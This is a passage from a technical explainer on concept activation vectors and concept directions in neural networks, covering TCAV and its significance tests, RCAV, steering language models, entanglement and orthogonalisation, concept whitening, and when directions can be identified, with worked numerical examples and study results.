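g(z) = z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃.

The gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every image. Scaled to length 1, the mean difference is (1, 0, 0), and the sensitivity along it is 1. The separating normal scaled to length 1 is (0.78, −0.62, 0), and the sensitivity along it is

(1 − 2 × 0.8) / √1.64 ≈ −0.47.

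The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the mean difference and 0 with the separating normal. Adding stripes to an image moves its activation by (2, 0, 0) and raises the class score by 2, so the TCAV score of 1 is correct here. The separating normal gives 0 because a step along it also lowers z₂, which has twice the weight of z₁ in the class score.

Even a random set of images produces a direction and a score, so Kim and colleagues add a significance test. They repeat the analysis, typically 500 times, with a new random reference set each time. A direction unrelated to the class should raise the model's output for the class about as often as it lowers it, so its scores should average 0.5. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, using a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to account for multiple tests. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier,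 "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the difference from 0.5 was not statistically significant.

The t-test can filter out directions that vary from run to run, but it cannot detect a direction that is wrong in the same way every time. With enough images, the separating normal in the numerical example would give a score of 0 in almost every run. This result would pass the t-test and wrongly indicate that stripes count against the class.

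### The original experiments

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues reused the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. This time they trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. For each class, they computed an image direction from its pictures and a caption direction from images in which they kept the caption and shuffled all other pixels. They again used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth.

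All four networks recognised cabs mainly by the image, regardless of how reliable their training captions were, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption and others on the image. The networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the image concept. In the heatmap study, which used two of these four networks, when one of the two heatmap methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

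In ordinary classifiers, many results matched common sense. For example, "red" was relevant to fire engines and "striped" to zebras. Others revealed biases, such as "female" being relevant to the class "apron". For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, which agreed with earlier visualisations showing that a network had learned to include the arm holding a dumbbell as part of it.

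In the medical test, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade. The doctor consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the aneurysms may explain why, but the team did not alter them in the images to see whether the errors disappeared.

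### Sign and size

TCAV counts how often a sensitivity is positive and ignores how large it is. If the class weights in the numerical example were (0.001, 2, 2), the score along the mean difference would still be 1, although stripes would hardly affect the class. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that another measure could include the size, but they value a simple share because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. A high score shows that the effect is consistent, and an analyst who wants to know how important it is also has to report the sensitivities.

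The score contains even less information near the output. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can only be 0 or 1 when the head is linear. If g_k(z) = u · z + b, the gradient is u for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity, u · v. The score is 1 if this product is positive and 0 otherwise. This case is common, because ResNet, Inception and DenseNet classifiers have only a linear layer after the final average pooling.

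This also complicates comparisons between layers. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed that scores move further from the neutral value in layers closer to the output, which they attribute to the head becoming more nearly linear. Kim and colleagues had found that a race concept had a stronger signal for the class "ping-pong ball" in later layers, but that increase alone does not show that the concept has more influence there.

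### Larger steps and false positives

A derivative describes an infinitely small step, while the head may respond differently to a larger one. The method of Pfau and colleagues, RCAV, therefore takes a step of fixed length α, usually 10, and measures the change in the class's probability p_k:

s(x) = p_k(z + αv) − p_k(z).

RCAV was tested on single images using a network trained on slides of lymph node tissue. The contrast of the cancerous slides had been increased, so the network could use contrast as a shortcut. The network's sensitivity to contrast was measured by changing each test image's contrast by 3% and recording how much the prediction changed. RCAV ranked 92% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity, compared with 45% for TCAV and 50% for guessing. TCAV's 45% came from an early layer. In three later layers, it ranked 68 to 70% of the tissue pairs correctly, compared with 83 to 91%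 for RCAV. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV ranked 64% of pairs correctly and TCAV ranked 53%.

Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its first-order approximation, but their data on step size suggest an additional cause. In the early layer, the average response grew tenfold with each tenfold increase in the step from 0.1 to 10, as it would with a linear head. Even with a step of 0.1, RCAV put 81% of pairs in the right order. Some of the improvement probably comes from measuring a change in probability, where their version of TCAV measures a cosine similarity. A finite step also cannot correct a misleading direction. The head in the numerical example is linear, so a step of any length along the separating normal lowers the class score.

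RCAV's other change is to the significance test. It shuffles the labels of the concept examples, fits new directions to the shuffled labels, and counts how many of them have a score at least as extreme as the real one. As negative controls, Pfau and colleagues chose combinations that seemed unrelated, colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect in every layer they tested. RCAV found none after correction for multiple tests. To separate the effect of the score from that of the test, they tried both scores with both tests on the shark class, without the correction:

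| Significance test | False positives with RCAV's score | False positives with TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test makes the larger difference. According to Pfau and colleagues, the scores of meaningless directions do not follow a normal distribution, and the t-test underestimates how much they vary. With hundreds of runs, the t-test also becomes sensitive to very small departures from 0.5. The false-positive rates are less certain, because nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks.

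### Unstable scores and disagreeing layers

TCAV scores can vary from run to run and from layer to layer. Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how the analyst computes the direction. They computed 30 directions per concept with an SVM and 30 with the mean difference, for one text classifier and for three image classifiers on each of four datasets. In 11 of these 13 combinations of model and dataset, the scores varied less with the mean difference. For a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, for example, the average standard deviation was 0.11 with the mean difference and 0.27 with the SVM.

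The mean difference can still give the wrong sign when there are few examples. In the numerical example, with normally distributed noise, the estimated mean difference would have a negative sensitivity, and thus a TCAV score of 0, in about 9% of draws with 30 images on each side and about 3% with 60. Most of the error comes from z₃, which is unrelated to stripes but varies a lot and has a large weight in the class score.

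To compare layers, Aslam and colleagues define agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two layers' TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They use the penultimate layer, which has only a linear layer after it, as the reference. These are their results for ResNet-50 on melanoma images and on ImageNet, where they tested the concept "stripes" on several animal classes:

| Layer, counting back from the penultimate | Melanoma, mean difference | Melanoma, SVM | ImageNet, mean difference | ImageNet, SVM |
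|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

E-TCAV uses the penultimate layer's score in place of the scores of the last few layers. The penultimate layer's score requires only one dot product, u · v, and using it cut the running time by 13 to 32% in the E-TCAV paper's measurements. For complex datasets such as ImageNet, the paper recommends the SVM instead of the mean difference.

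High agreement does not show that the scores are correct, since two layers can share the same error. Scores can also differ between layers for a good reason. If stripes raise the zebra score in some images and lower it in others, the concept's score may be 0.6 at an earlier layer, but it can only be 0 or 1 at the penultimate layer. Substituting one layer for another can fail even very close to the output. In a DenseNet trained on faces, the agreement between the penultimate layer and the one just before it was 0.20 with mean-difference concept directions.

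### Manipulating the reference set

Whoever chooses the reference set can influence the result, because the set helps determine the concept direction. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a worst case with a ResNet-18 trained on the small images in CIFAR-10. Manipulating the non-concept activations changed the direction, which pushed the sensitivities of selected classes towards positive or negative values and shifted the TCAV scores accordingly. The attack worked directly on activations, so it does not establish that a plausible set of photographs would have the same effect.

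Repeating the analysis with many random reference sets, as Kim and colleagues do, protects against an unlucky draw. It offers less protection if someone has chosen the pool the sets come from. Publishing the reference images lets others inspect them and repeat the test with their own.

### Steering along a concept direction

A more direct test is steering, in which the analyst replaces z with

z + αv

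and observes how the model's behaviour changes. The number α sets the strength of the step. Steering is the language-model counterpart of RCAV's finite step, except that the outcome is often a whole generated text. Removing a concept from the activations is a separate kind of intervention.

A strong push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a change in the output does not by itself show that the concept caused it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) therefore compares its directions with 100 random ones of the same length. Steering can also produce activations that no real input would produce. A successful test shows that the head responds to the direction, but the model may make little use of it on ordinary inputs.

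Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the directions that are best for reading and for steering. They used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. From labelled texts they computed a continuous family of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(z̄₊ − z̄₋),

where I is the identity matrix. With λ near zero, the covariance matrix Σ has its full effect, and if Σ is invertible the result is the best separating normal. As λ grows, w_λ approaches the mean difference. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

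The best directions for reading and steering differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. The numerical example behaves the same way, since w_λ points along (1 + λ, −0.8, 0) and a step along it raises the class score only if λ is greater than 0.6. For sentiment, however, a direction between the two extremes had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts for reading and steering matched.

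A smaller experiment on conflicting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain text, supports the same conclusion. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), the best steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 on the paper's measure of success. A vector adjusted for covariance, which should have been the best if only separability mattered, scored 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition.

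### When detection and control come apart

In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, Galeone and colleagues found one behaviour that a single direction both detects and controls, and another for which this did not hold. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in markup for displaying code. To get a direction for this behaviour, the team subtracted the output weights for the markup symbol from those for an opening brace. The direction separated wrapped from unwrapped answers, and adding it in the last six layers removed the wrapping from every answer. None of the 100 random directions did so. However, this direction did not come from labelled examples, and a direction computed from the activations of wrapped and unwrapped answers was almost perpendicular to it.

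The other behaviour was inventing facts about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions about invented entities from 50 about real ones (AUROC 1.000). Adding the mean difference between the two groups made the model refuse such questions less often and invent more. This is compatible with the finding that steering tends to work better with the mean difference, because the labels marked whether an entity was fake, while the desired behaviour was a refusal. The model can represent that a name is unfamiliar without the later layers turning that information into a refusal. Galeone and colleagues also think that this mean difference captured differences in the structure of the prompts.

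A separate refusal direction was built from the output weights of words such as "cannot". Its cosine similarity with a detection direction built the same way was 0.12, and across four models this value ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Rotating the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction produced refusals for 73% of obviously invented names and 60% of more plausible ones, with 1.8% false positives.

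Galeone and colleagues found that this cosine does not predict whether a direction can steer a model, so the analyst has to try the intervention. Many different directions detect a concept equally well, and this cosine depends on which one the analyst uses. For example, two directions that detected fake entities perfectly or nearly perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. When Galeone and colleagues computed the cosine in the same independent way for behaviours that could and could not be steered, it was close to chance for both.

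### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction may steer a model on some inputs but not others. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions. The share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points among those the models repeated consistently.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences by splitting the effect of a small step into three factors. They represent a concept by a set of words that express it, so "refusal" might include "cannot" and "won't", and measure its expression as the total probability of these words. Let r be a vector with a 1 for each of the concept's words and a 0 for every other word. A small step v in the activation changes the score of word i by aᵢ, which the matrix of derivatives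 J gives as a = Jv. The word's probability pᵢ then changes by approximately

pᵢ(aᵢ − ā),

where ā is the average of all the changes, weighted by probability. Words whose scores rise by more than the average become more likely. Adding up the changes for the concept's words gives the covariance of r and Jv under the model's probabilities, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

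effect ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the output overall. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words before the step. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.03 when q is 0.001. The correlation, called alignment, shows whether the step favours the concept's words over others. If it is negative, adding the direction makes the concept less likely.

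Shafran and Geva tested this with 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added each concept's mean difference to the activations in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. With all three low, the effect was almost zero. Some of this follows from the formula, which multiplies the factors, so one small factor makes the predicted effect small. But the formula strictly applies only to tiny steps, and the experiment adds evidence that it also predicts the results of real interventions.

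Capacity was concentrated in a small part of the latent space. By this measure, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. These directions changed with the context. The mean-difference direction had 26% more capacity than a linear probe's direction and 90% more than a random one, which may help explain why it often steers better. On responsiveness, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words already among the most likely 2.5%, as long as the text remained fluent.

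The best direction for promoting a concept also depended on the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different passages had a cosine below 0.2. A direction from one passage kept less than a tenth of its alignment in another in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding the direction for "green" at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final position. The final position had more capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word. A TCAV score or a steering result from one set of inputs may therefore not apply to another.

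Shafran and Geva also used these findings to make probes better at steering. For each concept, they found the directions with the highest average capacity and trained a linear probe restricted to them. With 128 directions, the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while the probes' accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The constrained probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, which is much simpler to compute.

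## Directions that mix several concepts

A direction computed for "striped" from images of zebras may also represent grass, because zebras usually stand on grass. Two concepts are entangled if moving an activation along one concept's direction also changes how strongly the activation represents the other. A TCAV score for either concept then combines the effects of both.

### Where entanglement comes from

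The labelled data can cause a direction to mix concepts. For example, if the striped photographs contain more grass than the reference set, the direction for stripes may also represent grass. Choosing photographs so that both sets contain similar amounts of grass can fix this.

Entanglement can also come from the network, which may represent two concepts with overlapping activations. This can happen when the concepts usually occurred together in its training images, as "blue" and "sky" do. Balancing the labelled examples doesn't remove this overlap.

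A third cause of mixing is that the flattened activation of a convolutional layer has separate entries for each image position. If the stripes are on the left in every example image of stripes, the direction will represent "stripes on the left".

### Stripes and grass in the numerical example

In the numerical example, the activation is z₁ = t + n₁, z₂ = n₂, z₃ = n₃, and the stripe direction is (1, 0, 0). Suppose z₂ measures how much grass the photograph shows, so n₂ is a graded label for "grass". The covariance formula for the mean difference, cov(z, n₂) / var(n₂), gives the grass direction (0.8, 1, 0). Its cosine with the stripe direction is 0.8/√1.64 ≈ 0.62.

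This overlap comes from the network, where z₁ tends to be higher when there is more grass. The labels do not cause it, because t and n₂ are independent and striped images contain no more grass than others. Unbalanced examples would add a second error. If the striped photographs had on average one unit more grass than the reference set, the mean difference would be (2, 0, 0) + (0.8, 1, 0) = (2.8, 1, 0), about 20° away from the stripe direction.

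A common remedy is to make the two directions orthogonal by subtracting from one its projection onto the other. Adjusting "grass" gives (0, 1, 0). Adjusting "striped" instead gives (1, −0.8, 0), which is the separating normal. An analyst could also turn both by the same angle, about 19° each. The choice affects the sensitivity of the class score used earlier, g(z) = z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃:

| Adjustment | "Striped" | "Grass" | Sensitivity to "striped" |
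|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Only "grass" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Both equally | (1, −0.35, 0) | (0.35, 1, 0) | 0.28 |
| Only "striped" | (1, −0.8, 0) | (0.8, 1, 0) | −0.47 |

Three of the four pairs are orthogonal, but stripes count for the class under some of them and against it under others. Adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0, 0), so the stripe directions in the last two rows are wrong. The activations and labels are not enough to determine the grass direction. Adding grass to a photograph might move its activation by (0.8, 1, 0), or it might raise only z₂ while something else in grassy scenes, such as outdoor light, raises z₁. To tell which, the analyst would need pairs of images that differ only in the grass.

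### Entanglement and TCAV scores

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies entanglement and two related problems, disagreement between layers and dependence on location. Its synthetic dataset, Elements, contains images of several small objects. The researchers control each object's colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position, so they know which concepts define each class.

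They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red, and in the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as repeated directions for a single concept.

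The entanglement also affected TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first version. In the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues call the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, which they think makes it unlikely that the network used colour. However, perfect accuracy only shows that the network does not need red. Only triangles were red in this version, so red could still have raised the class score. Recolouring the objects and measuring the change in the class score would test this.

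### Disagreement between layers and dependence on location

Let f be the part of the network between two layers, and let v₁ and v₂ be directions for the same concept in the earlier and the later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call the directions consistent if a step along either has the same effect on the later layer:

f(z + v₁) = f(z) + v₂ for every input.

They prove that, if f is differentiable, this requires f to be the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period v₁. f is unlikely to have this form in a trained network. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, some error remained even when they optimised v₂ to match v₁. The usual directions matched less well than the optimised ones but better than random ones.

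The TCAV scores of different layers still agreed in most cases. Agreement averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in ImageNet, on a scale from 0 (half the layers score above the level of random directions and half below) to 1 (all layers are on the same side). Agreement was 0.5 or less in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest. For the class "solid red squares", for instance, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although the shape directions were over 93% accurate in both.

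To detect dependence on location, the team calculated the spatial norm for each image position, which is the length of the part of the concept direction that belongs to that position. The norms were on average even across the image when the stripes could be anywhere, but larger on one side when the stripes were always on that side.

Directions that mix several concepts can also be useful. In a network that had to recognise "striped triangles on the left", the direction for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random directions. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as the class required.

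Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing directions in several layers, comparing the cosines between the directions of related concepts with the expected values, and mapping the directions' spatial norms.

### The checks on a melanoma classifier

The team applied these checks to a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma. They used 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks, and three possible artefacts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. The clinical directions were only 50 to 65% accurate when the reference set was random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the reference set was images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

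The cosines between concept directions gave reason to doubt the TCAV scores. With the second reference set, "regular vascular structures" was most similar to its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", with a cosine of 0.11, and its cosines with all other concepts were zero or negative. The two directions were probably similar because they shared a reference set, so both included whatever distinguishes lesions with vascular structures from those without. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither reference set gave meaningful scores for the clinical concepts, although the scores looked plausible because irregular or atypical features scored high for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. A relative direction, with irregular structures as the examples and regular ones as the reference set, would test the difference between the two more directly.

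The directions for the artefacts were 80 to 90% accurate, but the one for dark borders relied mostly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the examples improved its accuracy, though its spatial norms stayed uneven. For rulers, the score in one layer suggested a positive influence on the malignant class, but the score in another layer suggested a negative influence. The two directions differed in accuracy by less than 1%, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one over the other.

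### Penalising overlap

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, compute the directions for many concepts together and penalise overlap between them. They add a term to L_CAV, the regression loss whose solution is the mean difference:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

Each row of C is a concept direction scaled to length 1, so the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between directions. The identity matrix I cancels the ones on the diagonal, so the penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different concepts, and α sets its weight.

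They tested the method on VGG16 and ResNet18 networks with two datasets. CelebA contains celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together. The other dataset contains artificial birds, and each type of beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the directions were almost perfectly orthogonal. Their average AUROC for detecting the concepts often rose at first and then settled slightly below its initial value. In VGG16 on CelebA, AUROC increased most for "pale skin" and decreased most for "young".

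Erogullari and colleagues use AUROC as a proxy for whether a direction is correct. In the numerical example, however, the separating normal gives the class sensitivity the wrong sign even though it has a higher AUROC than the mean difference (0.99 against 0.92 with normally distributed noise).

Their tests of steering and removal are therefore more informative. In example images from an image generator, the ordinary "necktie" direction also added moustaches and glasses to some portraits, while the orthogonal one added the tie and changed the rest of the portrait less.

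For the removal test, the researchers inserted a timestamp into 40% of the portraits labelled blond and 0.5% of the others, so that a network could learn it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations helped only slightly when every test image had a timestamp, and it considerably lowered accuracy on clean images. Removing the orthogonal direction instead gave good accuracy on both. Orthogonality is easier to justify here than for most concepts, because the timestamp and the box are separate objects that appear together only because the researchers combined them.

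### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change the network so that its latent space has a separate axis for each chosen concept. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales activations. It subtracts the average activation, then whitens the result by multiplying it by a matrix that gives every coordinate variance 1 and removes the correlations between coordinates. Rotation preserves these properties, so the module can rotate the space to maximise the values of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. Training alternates between the network's main task and this rotation, updating the rotation every 20 batches.

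Whitening the activations in the numerical example would make the directions for stripes and grass exactly orthogonal, because their labels are uncorrelated, without our having to choose which direction to adjust. If a linear probe can predict the labels of two concepts perfectly, the cosine between their mean-difference directions after whitening equals the correlation between their labels. Whitening removes the overlap that comes from the network but keeps the overlap that comes from the data, so perpendicular axes cannot match both mean differences for correlated concepts such as "beard" and "necktie".

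Chen and colleagues added the module to four pretrained scene classifiers and trained each for one more pass through the data. Accuracy changed little, by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. In a ResNet18 with seven concepts, the average cosine between activations of images showing different concepts was 0.05, compared with about 0.74 in a standard network. Some of this difference may come from subtracting the average activation, because activations that all lie far from the origin in the same direction have high cosines with one another. Subtracting the average does not change the difference between two mean activations.

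An axis does not always represent the concept it is labelled with. When the module was in the second layer, the images with the highest values on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. When it was in the 16th layer, they showed airplanes. Concepts can still occur together when their axes are orthogonal. For example, an image of a person in bed had high values for both "person" and "bed". The main drawback for someone studying an existing classifier is that the module changes its latent space, so the results describe the new network, not the original one.

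### Whether distinct concepts should be orthogonal

Brown hair and black hair are distinct concepts, but the angle between their directions depends on the reference sets. Suppose that any hair adds a vector h to the activation, and that brown, black and blond hair add further vectors r, k and l. Let all four have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. These are the mean differences for brown and black:

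| Reference set | "Brown hair" | "Black hair" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without hair | h + r | h + k | 0.5 |
| Equal numbers with each of the other two colours | r − (k + l)/2 | k − (r + l)/2 | −0.5 |
| Only people with the other colour | r − k | k − r | −1 |

In this idealised network, none of the three comparisons gives a cosine of zero, even though each colour has its own perpendicular vector. Nicolson and colleagues found such negative cosines between colours in Elements, where each object has only one colour. They concluded that the direction for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". This is useful for changing someone's hair from brown to black, because the step should remove brown as it adds black. Making the two directions orthogonal would work against that. CelebA has separate labels for brown and black hair, and the basic penalty of Erogullari and colleagues pushes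 this pair towards orthogonality like any other. A weighted version lets an analyst relax the penalty for chosen pairs.

A part and its whole cause a different problem, because the part implies the whole. Suppose a bird adds (1, 0) to the activation, a visible beak adds (0, 1), and half of the bird photographs show the beak. With photographs without birds as the reference set, the direction for "beak" is (1, 1) and the one for "bird" is (1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.95. Making "beak" orthogonal to "bird" gives (−0.2, 0.4). A step along this vector adds beak but removes bird, a combination not found in ordinary photographs. If the reference set is instead birds seen from behind, the direction for "beak" is (0, 1), which is the actual effect of a beak. Its cosine with "bird" is still 0.45, because many bird photographs show beaks. A well-chosen reference set therefore isolates the part better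 than orthogonality does.

### When directions can be identified

Without labels, it is harder still to tell which directions are right. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, suppose that a set of underlying components, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, generates each image. They also assume that the activation is a linear mixture of these components, z = Dc, with an invertible matrix D. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to recover each of them, apart from their order and scale. They give sufficient conditions for four methods:

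| Method | Conditions on the components | Conditions on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Encodes them in orthogonal directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Any invertible mixture |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Each affects different pixels | Any invertible mixture, but responds only to changes in the components |
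| Independent mechanisms | Effects on the pixels are orthogonal and vary in relative size between images | As for disjoint mechanisms |

If two independent components are normally distributed with equal variance, rotating them produces another such pair, so ICA cannot identify the true pair from the activations. The last two methods allow the components to be correlated.

Only PCA needs an orthogonal encoding, which Leemann and colleagues consider "rather unlikely in practice". Their experiments support this view. They trained four types of autoencoder (networks that compress and rebuild images) on pictures of simple shapes in which one of three pairs of properties was correlated, then scored how well each method recovered the true properties. PCA did worse than the network's own axes in all 12 combinations of autoencoder and pair. The disjoint method did best in 11, scoring up to 29% better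 than the axes.

No method scored best in every setting. In a classifier trained on uncorrelated properties, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint method 0.37, out of a maximum of 1. With a moderate correlation between two colours, ICA scored 0.31 and the disjoint method 0.39.

Some concepts do not meet these conditions. If "left sky" and "right sky" always affect their pixels in the same way, the method based on independent mechanisms cannot distinguish them from "upper sky" and "lower sky". A beak and a bird share pixels, so they do not meet the disjoint condition. Labels help by specifying which property to look for, but they can still leave a concept's effect undetermined, as with the stripes and grass in the numerical example.

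### Splitting a steering vector

A mean difference can also be split into several narrower directions. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a language model's activations on two sets of texts, one with the desired property and one without. The method pairs each token's activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second and takes the difference. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each difference from a few directions in a learned set. The set had 16 directions, with about four active at a time. To name a direction, the team steered the model with it and asked another language model to describe the change. Language models also filtered out directions that were irrelevant, redundant or inconsistent with their descriptions.

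The team used two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and two contrasts: medical against general texts, and unsafe against safe answers. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the medical vector split into cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, they steered responses to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main change in each, and computed the average cosine similarity between embeddings of these names. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors:

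| Contrast | Model and depth | Mean difference | Autoencoder parts | SVD parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen, half | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Medical | Qwen, three quarters | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Medical | Llama, half | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Medical | Llama, three quarters | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, half | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, three quarters | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
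| Unsafe | Llama, half | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Unsafe | Llama, three quarters | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The autoencoder's parts were on average more consistent than the mean difference in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the mean difference was already narrow and mainly represented cyberattacks. SVD scored higher than the autoencoder in five cases, although only one SVD direction passed the filter in each of the two deeper Llama cases. With more directions, the autoencoder found finer concepts, but SVD did not.

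Some of the improvement over the mean difference comes from the filter, which favours directions with a clear, describable effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues filtered randomly chosen differences in the same way, and these were less consistent than the autoencoder's directions in most settings. Language models did all the naming and scoring, with no human labels to check them against.

The autoencoder's directions have distinguishable effects on the text, but they need not be orthogonal. They depend on the training data, the random starting point and the size of the set. The concepts were broadly similar across starting points, but Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that a steering vector has only one correct decomposition.

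## Concepts that need a subspace or a region

A direction orders activations on a single scale, from less of a property to more of it. This works for "striped" if all striped images lie towards one end of the scale, but fails if they lie on both sides of the unstriped ones. It is less suited to "day of the week", because the days form a cycle. For such concepts, researchers use planes, larger subspaces or regions with curved boundaries.

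### From single units to curved regions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) distinguishes four linear ways to represent concepts, listed in the first four rows below. Curved regions are more general than any of these.

| Representation | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | A concept with a unit of its own | A concept spread over several units |
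| Orthogonal directions | Mixtures of units, at right angles to each other | Concepts whose effects overlap, such as "bird" and "beak" |
| Arbitrary direction | The amount of one property, at any angle to others | Values that do not lie along a line, such as weekdays |
| Subspace | Several quantities that belong together | Which of its points occur in practice |
| Curved region | Scattered clusters and bent boundaries | One vector that adds the concept to any input |

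Each row allows more arrangements than the one above it, but usually takes more labelled examples to fit.

### One filter or many

Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, matched each concept with single filters, the units of a convolutional layer. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested in *Net2Vec* whether combinations of filters match concepts better. They used the same Broden images and mainly studied AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers.

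In the segmentation task, the aim was to mark the part of an image that shows the concept. For each of 682 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi found the filter whose strongest activations best overlapped with the labelled regions in the training images. They then learned one weight per filter and marked the positions where the weighted sum of the thresholded activations was positive. In the classification task, they averaged each filter's activations over the image and used them to predict whether the concept was present. These are the shares of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on new images:

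| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Even for colours, combinations of filters scored up to four times as high as single filters. The exceptions are mostly due to a lack of data. In the fifth layer, a single filter classified 133 concepts better than a combination did, but 103 of these concepts had at most 20 positive training examples, so the learned weights probably overfitted. In segmentation, very small objects also caused failures.

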